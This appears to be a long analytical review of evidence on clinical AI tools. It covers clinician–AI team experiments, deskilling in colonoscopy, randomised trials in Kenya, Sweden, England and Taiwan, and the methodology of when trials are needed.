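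Physicians did this mostly by changing the plan slightly, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the vasopressors. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and looked for choices one step away from the recommendation. Physicians chose these neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did when the advice was good (21% versus 49%), but more often when it was poor (39% versus 26%). When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

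The same physicians also showed signs of automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 27% of cases, compared with 8% when unaided, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. The advice seems to have led some physicians into error and prompted others to reconsider. Seven wrote that the AI had made them examine the case more carefully, one of them because "I felt like someone else was watching over me." If physicians benefited because they felt watched, the benefit may fade once the tool becomes routine.

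In an earlier study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using AI tools on sepsis cases. The physicians used the information to resolve contradictions and consider alternatives, which would not show up in a count of accepted and rejected recommendations. The larger experiment measured agreement with an expert panel on written cases, so it cannot show that the repaired plans would have saved more patients.

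### When the pair does worse than its better member

The sepsis physicians did better than the AI on the cases they received. In many other experiments the AI does better than the person, who then often makes its results worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

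The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same pattern across many kinds of work. The researchers used AI agents to search for peer-reviewed experiments on people working with generative AI and extract the results, and they checked small samples of those results. By late October the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. To combine results from different tasks, it expresses differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores usually vary.

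People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average performer to the 70th percentile. But the human-AI pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the better of the two, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Without that test, an experiment can show that AI helps a doctor but not whether the doctor adds anything to the AI.

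The same team's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older AI systems, found that the result of pairing a human with an AI depended on which was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pairs outperformed their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One reason is that the right response to a disagreement depends on the system. A physician who is right in 75% of yes-or-no cases, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, will be right in three out of four disagreements with an AI that is 50% accurate, but in only one out of four with an AI that is 90% accurate. If she overrides both systems equally often, she will improve on the weaker one's results and worsen the stronger one's. She also has to tell good advice from bad in each case, and the health workers in Kano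 adopted helpful and harmful suggestions at nearly the same rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs performed better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The experiments also covered tasks as varied as writing and programming, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular medical decision.

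### Loss of skill after working with AI

Clinicians can correct an AI system only if they keep the skill to do so. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The first direct evidence in medicine came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4%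 of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5; summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed over those months may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients also differed, but the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection slightly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and doctors found cancer in six patients in the earlier group and eight in the later one. If the doctors did lose skill, they seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

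Later studies have been more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers withdrew it. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before AI.

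Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline that affected only those.

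In a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, Okumura and colleagues likewise found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

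Loss of skill is a reasonable concern, but current evidence does not establish it, and it did not appear in the best-designed study so far. In all three studies, the doctors had trained without AI and were looking for growths on a screen, so the results are weak evidence about doctors who learn to diagnose with an LLM from their first day.

### What a human's final decision is worth

Human review improves an AI system's accuracy only if the reviewer's overrides are right more often than wrong. This matters because hospitals and developers often defend an AI system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects 20 of them but wrongly overrides 30 of the 950 correct answers raises the total to 60 errors.

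This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. If the system renews prescriptions and an override means that a doctor phones the patient, stopping 20 dangerous renewals is well worth 30 needless calls. A human veto is most useful where pausing to check does little harm and the error could be grave. In an emergency like sepsis, where delay can also kill, the reviewer needs to be right much more often.

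Experts also have to pay attention to the advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes an emergency department where doctors could choose whether to open an AI tool. Over four weeks, use fell from 68% to 30%, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. A doctor who ignores optional advice loses only its benefits. But if tired doctors pay as little attention to recommendations that take effect unless somebody objects, the AI will mostly be making the final decisions.

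A hospital can test human review of AI advice before relying on it as a safeguard. It can insert known errors into practice cases and count how many of them clinicians catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. It can also withhold the advice in a random sample of practice cases to find out how well clinicians decide unaided. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override the system, but a low rate could mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it. Without tests on practice cases, a promise that a human will make the final decision is not a good reason to accept weaker evidence about the AI.

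## Randomised trials that measured what happened to patients

Practice cases end when the clinician commits to an answer, so they can't show whether patients fare better. Measuring that requires testing the AI system in working clinics and waiting for patients to recover or get worse. Two large studies have tested AI Consult, the tool Penda Health built for its clinics in Nairobi. One mainly assessed the care clinicians gave, and the other followed their patients.

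### Two studies of AI Consult

In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues, most of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians then checked visit records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care.

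Penda also phoned patients afterwards. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down, and AI Consult makes clinicians write more down. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Over the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. These clinicians may have been learning to treat patients better, to keep fuller notes, or both.

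The later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two family physicians reviewed each reported problem and decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which clinicians had the tool. The physicians counted three kinds of events as failures: return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned transfers to a hospital or emergency department, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death.

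AI Consult improved the notes again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record were about 70% higher with the tool. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

In these raw figures, the odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning the odds were 23% lower with the tool. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other, and for rare events it is close to the ratio of the risks.

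The most likely reason for the reversal is that the AI and control patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group. The investigators randomised clinicians rather than patients, and with only 103 clinicians, chance can easily produce this kind of imbalance. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group was concentrated, that group will look worse even if the tool helps.

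The adjusted analysis accounts for which clinic and clinician each patient saw. It gives the better estimate because it removes a difference unrelated to the tool. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but they are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

Even the adjusted result doesn't establish whether the tool reduces failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, including no effect. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day, so this could mean five fewer failures a day, at an LLM cost of about four US cents per patient.

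The investigators planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. It provides good evidence against a benefit that large but little evidence about a smaller one. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days", which is a stronger claim than their interval supports. They found no significant reduction, but the tool may still have prevented some failures.

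The investigators also call the tool safe. No serious harm appeared to result from it, and 14 patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.30 to 1.94) includes almost a doubling of the odds of these events. They acknowledge that the trial could not rule out rare harms, and that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

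### What clinicians did with the red alerts

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, the most serious kind. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%. They considered 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% clearly so, and were neutral about the rest.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). These must include at least 289 of the 573 cases in which clinicians partly followed the advice, because they followed it fully or not at all in only 427.

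A human reviewer is supposed to choose the good parts of the advice, and by the panel's standard these clinicians often chose badly. They might have done better to follow red alerts by default, but the ratings do not show how many patients would have recovered faster if they had. Advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being better than the clinician's own plan. The clinicians had also met the patients, and may have known that someone could not afford a test or had already tried a drug.

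### Fewer errors without a clear benefit

One possible reason better-rated care made so little measurable difference to patients is that most errors do no visible harm within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, while in the later trial treatment failed in only 2% of patients. Even if every failure had resulted from a treatment error, cutting those errors by 13% would have lowered the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a change too small for this trial to detect.

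Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, also says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses seen in primary care get better by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may have little effect on outcomes.

Some benefits could also take longer than 14 days to appear. Untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke years later, but the trial found no sign of a delayed benefit for that condition. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults and started treatment in 23 of the 132 newly diagnosed patients, compared with 5.5% and 36 of 153 without the tool. Chance could explain both differences. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with a fever was also similar, at 76% with the tool and 79% without.

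These comparisons involve fairly small numbers, but they make it more likely that some of the improvement in ratings came from better notes. Penda was also a hard place to show a benefit, because it already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, and because clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned. A clinic with weaker care might gain more.

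### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software sorted scans by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot possible cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports further results from the trial by Lång and colleagues, which had earlier reported how many cancers screening found but not how many it missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

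MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The investigators had set the margin at 20%, so the AI would pass if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The margin is a judgment about what women and health services should accept. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women.

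The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although some press reports described the central estimate as a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Knowing that results are not much worse may be enough for a screening service short of radiologists, because the AI also reduced the number of readings. A service that wanted AI to prevent missed cancers would need stronger evidence.

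Screening with AI was also more sensitive, finding 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of the interval, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. False alarms were equally rare, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

The higher sensitivity looks less impressive beside the number of interval cancers. Together the figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have become evident within two years.

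Some cancers found at screening might otherwise have grown slowly and turned up at a later screening, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which can lead to surgery and other treatment that a woman did not need. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity by the same amount.

The AI group had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59). This is hopeful, but the numbers are small and the investigators did not present them as a formal test. Following both groups through later screening rounds could help show whether the AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier. If it is, the control group should gradually catch up in the total number found, but if the control group never catches up, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. Nobody has yet measured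 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer in this trial.

### Faster X-ray reports in England

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts. An AI system analysed every X-ray, and radiology staff could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on those first. The trial therefore measured the effect of reporting suspicious X-rays first, and had no comparison group without AI.

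On the days with alerts, the typical wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. None of the later steps became significantly faster. The typical time from X-ray to CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually comes next, was 53 days with and without alerts. Many of those scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but among patients who had a scan within two weeks, the typical wait was also the same, at eight days. The 558 patients with lung cancer typically waited 44 days for a diagnosis with alerts and 46 days without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did not start treatment sooner with alerts, and their cancers were at similar stages.

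Thirteen hours is about 1% of a 44-day wait, so the saving would have made little difference even if all of it had reached patients. NHS guidance says that patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 scans in the trial met that deadline. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza said in the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. After the X-ray was reported, somebody still had to tell the patient, find a scanner slot and arrange a clinic appointment.

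A smaller trial had given good reason to hope for more. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported on X-rays immediately, so patients with suspicious results could go straight to a CT scan the same day. The typical time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the trial included only 49 people with lung cancer.

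The AI's readings may still have been useful. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal and the human report did not. These patients typically waited 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both marked the X-ray as abnormal. This comparison is not randomised, so it does not show that following the AI would have saved them two months. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks is probably fainter than one that everybody notices, and it might have taken longer to diagnose in any case.

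Following the AI every time could also have delayed diagnosis for other patients. It disagreed with the human report on 30% of all X-rays. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in about four-fifths. A hospital that ordered a CT scan after every disagreement would soon have a longer queue for scans.

### An alert about the risk of death in Taiwan

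In 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed 88 published randomised trials of medical AI and found none whose main aim was to reduce deaths. A few days later, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* that an AI alert had reduced deaths in a trial in Taiwan. The AI uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial covered 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals.

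Physicians of patients in the intervention group received the AI's report, with a warning if the risk score was above a set threshold. About one hospital patient in ten scored that high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. A benefit is therefore likely, but the reduction in the death rate could be much smaller than the estimated 17%.

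Almost all of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate fell by 31%. Topol puts this at seven lives saved per 100 such patients, which implies that over a fifth of them died without the alert. A real effect should appear in this group, because the system sent no warnings about anyone else. Flagged patients also received more intensive care. But patients with high-risk ECGs died of many causes, including cancer and sepsis, and the investigators could not establish exactly how the alerts saved lives.

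The alert warned that a patient might die but did not prescribe a treatment. This makes it easier to follow safely than the sepsis alert in Nevada, which came with a protocol for giving fluids. A physician could respond by examining the patient again and choosing a treatment that suited what she found. The trial supports taking such a warning seriously, but it doesn't show which treatment should follow.

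A single trial with an interval that ends at 0.99 needs repeating, especially because many of its investigators may profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a later review, still lists it as the only randomised trial in its field whose main result was a reduction in deaths. *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (2025) builds on the same trial, so it is not an independent test.

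The trial closest to a follow-up, also from Taiwan, is *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. It tested an AI system that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart in hospital patients' ECGs. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), a review of trials in heart disease and stroke, reports that the system raised the rate of new diagnoses by half. Deaths within 30 days barely differed, at 4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the system looked for a particular heart problem rather than for patients close to death. But it shows that an AI system can help doctors diagnose more disease without a visible effect on survival.

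### From the AI's output to the patient

The trials in Kenya, Sweden, England and Taiwan all tested an AI system together with whatever people did in response to it.

| Trial | What the AI's output did | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Warned a clinician about a possible error | The clinician had to change the plan, and the change had to matter within 14 days |
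| Gommers and colleagues, Sweden | Set the number of readers and helped them to find cancers | A reader had to agree that the scan was suspicious |
| Woznitza and colleagues, England | Moved an X-ray up the queue | Staff had to report on it, contact the patient and find a scanner slot |
| Lin and colleagues, Taiwan | Warned a physician that a patient might die | The physician had to reassess someone who was already in hospital |

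In Sweden, nobody had to decide whether to follow the AI's sorting of the scans, and a reader who saw something suspicious could order further tests through the screening programme's normal process. In Taiwan, the warning reached a doctor who could act on it within hours. In England, the wait for the next appointment cancelled out the time the AI saved. The Kenyan clinicians could act at once, but they usually followed only part of the advice, and few of their patients were in danger.

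Equally accurate advice can help different numbers of patients, depending on how often acting on it prevents a bad outcome. Suppose an AI system gives useful advice about 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and clinicians act on it for 500 of them. If acting on the advice prevents a bad outcome in one patient out of 50, as it might with minor illnesses, 10 people benefit. If it prevents one in 14, roughly the rate among patients with high-risk ECGs in the Taiwanese trial, about 36 do.

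This explanation fits the four results, but it was formed after they were known, and the trials also differ in illness, type of AI and outcome measured. Two other trials in the review by Ong and colleagues fit it reasonably well. In China, an AI system that supported hospital doctors' decisions about 21,603 stroke patients reduced the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease by 26% over three months. In Britain, giving health services AI stethoscopes and training staff to use them did not increase diagnoses of heart failure in a trial covering about 1.5 million patients.

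A better test of the explanation would randomise how hospitals respond as well as the AI. For example, some English hospitals could offer same-day CT scans while others kept their usual appointments, and each hospital could switch the AI's alerts on and off by day. If the alerts shortened the time to diagnosis only where same-day scans were available, the delay in the usual pathway would probably explain why LungIMPACT found no benefit. If same-day scans helped equally without the alerts, hospitals could spend the money on scanners instead of the AI.

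The trials also support different decisions. LungIMPACT gives hospitals with similar delays a good reason not to pay for AI that only reorders the queue. But staff could see the AI's assessment of each X-ray in both groups, so the trial doesn't justify a radiologist ignoring it.

### How many trials measure patient outcomes

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 54 randomised trials published up to January 2026. In 40 of them (74%) the main result favoured the AI. Nine found no significant difference, four had mixed results, and one favoured ordinary care. The review classifies diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, in the same category as symptoms and deaths, so a system that helped doctors find more growths in the bowel counts as a clinical success whether or not anyone avoided cancer.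 The 74% therefore can't be read as the share of trials in which AI made patients healthier.

Ong and colleagues separate these outcomes more clearly, although only for heart disease and stroke. Of the 31 randomised trials they found, 22 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Most of those measures concerned steps in care, such as how long a scan took or how many patients received a diagnosis. Only three trials had a main measure that the reviewers counted as a hard clinical endpoint. These were the ECG-alert trial, the Chinese stroke trial, and a trial in which AI guided doctors in destroying small areas of heart tissue to stop an irregular heartbeat from returning.

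All three trials found a benefit, compared with 19 of the other 28. Evidence about patient outcomes is therefore scarce mostly because there have been few trials, not because trials have repeatedly failed. But three successes are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. The reviewers considered only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. When they combined three trials of AI that analyses medical images, they found that patients in the AI groups had 26% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but leaving out any one of the trials made the result compatible with chance. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome they combined.

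Only one of the 31 trials tested an LLM. Its main measure was whether specialists preferred cardiologists' assessments written with the LLM's help or without it. The specialists preferred the assisted assessments in 47% of cases and the unassisted ones in 33%. Physicians in Nairobi also preferred clinicians' work when it was done with an LLM, but it is still uncertain whether the patients there benefited.

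## When a trial is needed, and how far its result carries

Trials that measure patient outcomes are slow and expensive, so most hospitals will have to judge an AI system without one or rely on one run elsewhere. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, the economist Deaton and the philosopher Cartwright argue that the best method depends on what people want to find out and what they already know. They reject the evidence hierarchy's implication that a trial is always the best evidence.

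### An average for the patients in the trial

In any single trial,

observed difference = average effect of the treatment + chance imbalance between the groups.

Randomisation would make imbalances between groups average out to zero if a trial were repeated many times, but people usually have only one trial to go on. Suppose 100 patients enter a trial of a treatment that does nothing. Half are severely ill, with a 25% risk of death, and half are mildly ill, with a 5% risk. If researchers split them at random into two groups of 50, about one trial in 14 will put at least 30 of the severely ill patients in the same group. With a 30–20 split, the expected death rates are 17% and 13%. In a trial of 2,000 patients, a split this uneven in proportion would practically never happen.

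Deaton and Cartwright accept that a confidence interval allows for this kind of bad luck. They object to treating the central estimate as the truth because it came from a trial. That is a good reason to read the whole interval, but a weak reason to prefer another design. They also warn that the interval can be too narrow when a few people have extreme results, as often happens with medical costs. In their simulated trials with 25 people per group and no average effect in the wider population, the usual test falsely indicated an effect up to 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

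It is harder to know where else the result applies. A treatment works only when certain other conditions are present, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. For example, a television left on can burn down a house, but only if the wiring is faulty and something flammable is nearby. A treatment will have the same average effect in two populations only if their support factors have the same net effect on average. Paying parents to send their children to school is a well-tested policy, yet 29 estimates of its effect on attendance range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

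An AI alert has support factors too. Suppose a warning about a patient's risk of death helps only if a physician responds within the hour and an intensive care bed is free. In the trial hospitals, both conditions hold for 72% of flagged patients, and the warning saves seven lives per 100 flagged patients. In a hospital where both hold for only 20%, it would save about two per 100, even with identical software and equally sick patients. The trial's confidence interval doesn't cover this difference. Estimating the benefit in another hospital requires knowing why the alert works and checking how often physicians there respond in time and a bed is free.

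An average can also hide differences between patients within the trial. *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Blunt, 2015) illustrates this with three imaginary painkillers. Half the patients rate their pain at 4 out of 10 before treatment, and half rate it at 8.

| Painkiller | Reduction in mild pain | Reduction in severe pain | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
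| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

A and B have the same average effect, but B does less for people in severe pain. C has the lowest average but helps those people most. The best plan is to give B for mild pain and C for severe pain, which reduces pain by 4.5 points on average. Nobody could discover that plan from the averages alone. Trials can report results for separate groups of patients, but researchers cannot randomly assign how severe a patient's pain is, so they can find that B works better in patients with mild pain without knowing whether the mildness is the reason.

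Jeremy Howick and colleagues defend hierarchies as rules of thumb for clinicians with little time. Blunt answers that a rule of thumb needs evidence that it leads to better care, and that nobody has adequately studied whether hierarchies do. His demand is fair, but it applies equally to the alternative he prefers, which is to weigh many kinds of evidence together.

### The same limits, plus confounding

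Defenders of trials reply that weaker designs have the same problems, plus confounding. Deaton and Cartwright agree that results from observational studies are no easier to apply elsewhere. A large German study of AI in breast screening shows how much confounding can matter.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Before any adjustment, they recalled more women for further tests in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). After the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each scan and how the AI had classified it, the recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group (37.4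 per 1,000, compared with 38.3).

The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth, but they depend on the researchers having identified the right confounders. The researchers checked for leftover bias with a placebo analysis, which should have found no difference in cancer detection. Its estimate was close to zero, but the confidence interval ran from −10% to +12%, which is wide compared with the 18% increase in detection they attributed to AI. Randomly assigning this many women would have made the two groups nearly identical from the start.

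Randomisation also helps when people have reason to distrust the researchers, as Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge. This matters for medical AI because vendors take part in much of the research. A trial therefore deserves priority when the question is whether an AI system helped the patients who took part. To predict whether the system will help its own patients, a hospital also needs to know about those patients, its staff and its equipment.

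### Effects too large for bias to explain

Some treatments work so well that a trial is unnecessary. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) suggest that an effect is very likely to be real if the rate of improvement with treatment is more than ten times the rate without it, and if a difference that large would have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance if the treatment did nothing. They are most confident when the effect is rapid and the condition was stable beforehand.

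One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, 720 periods of ten seconds had passed without any movement. Glasziou and colleagues count those periods as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero:

rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440.

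The probability that the bead would happen to come out in that period is 1 in 720, so the technique meets both conditions. The true ratio is probably lower, because people tend to report successes and forget failures. But the technique also worked for 15 of 19 children in a published series, and Glasziou and colleagues consider this enough to recommend it.

The threshold is ten because confounding cannot easily create such a large difference. If the treatment did nothing, a hidden factor would have to, for example, multiply the chance of recovery by 20 and be present in every treated patient but only one in 20 untreated patients. The misleading observational studies of hormone replacement therapy and beta-carotene had found relative risks of only about 2, or one half if the groups are compared in the opposite order.

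The German screening study fails the test. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a ratio of 1.18. Chance is an unlikely explanation (P is about 0.003, based on the confidence interval), but modest confounding could easily produce the difference. A hidden factor that doubled the chance of finding a cancer would be enough if 60% of women in the AI group had it and 36% of the others did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% increase in detection in Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, which is much better evidence that AI finds more cancers.

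Most AI advice will fail this test because most patients do reasonably well without it. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment failed for 2% of patients in the control group, so the tool would have had to lower that to 0.2% to reach a ratio of ten. An AI system that delivered an X-ray report in two minutes instead of two days would easily pass on speed, but the English trial of X-ray alerts showed that faster reports do not necessarily help patients.

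A trial can be unethical even when a treatment fails the test. Deaton and Cartwright discuss ECMO, a treatment for newborns with lung failure in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Its inventors had reduced deaths from 80% to 20%, a ratio of four. In a first trial, the one baby who received conventional treatment died, and all 11 who received ECMO lived. Doctors then ran another trial, in which four of the ten babies who received conventional treatment died and none of the nine who received ECMO did.

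Deaton and Cartwright think that ignoring earlier knowledge led to deaths in this case. However, six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived in the later trial, whereas only two would have been expected to survive at the old death rate. The benefit was real, but the early comparison probably exaggerated it.

### When accuracy is enough

Diagnostic tests sometimes do not need their own trial, even when their effect is modest. In 2006 Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes argued that evidence of accuracy can be enough if a new test finds the same kind of cases as the old one and trials have already shown that treating those cases works. An AI system that recognised the same diabetic eye disease as specialists do could qualify, because proven treatments for it already exist.

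The rule assumes that patients get the test and then the treatment. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, describe Google's introduction of such a system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs staff took because their quality was too low, often due to poor lighting. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to come back another day, and the system's accuracy on good photographs didn't help any who failed to return.

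The extra cases that a new test finds are harder to judge. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) explain in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* that existing treatment trials apply to these patients only if we assume that they are at high enough risk to need treatment and that treatment reduces their risk by about the same proportion as it did in the trials. The benefits must also outweigh the harm to people whom the new test wrongly flags.

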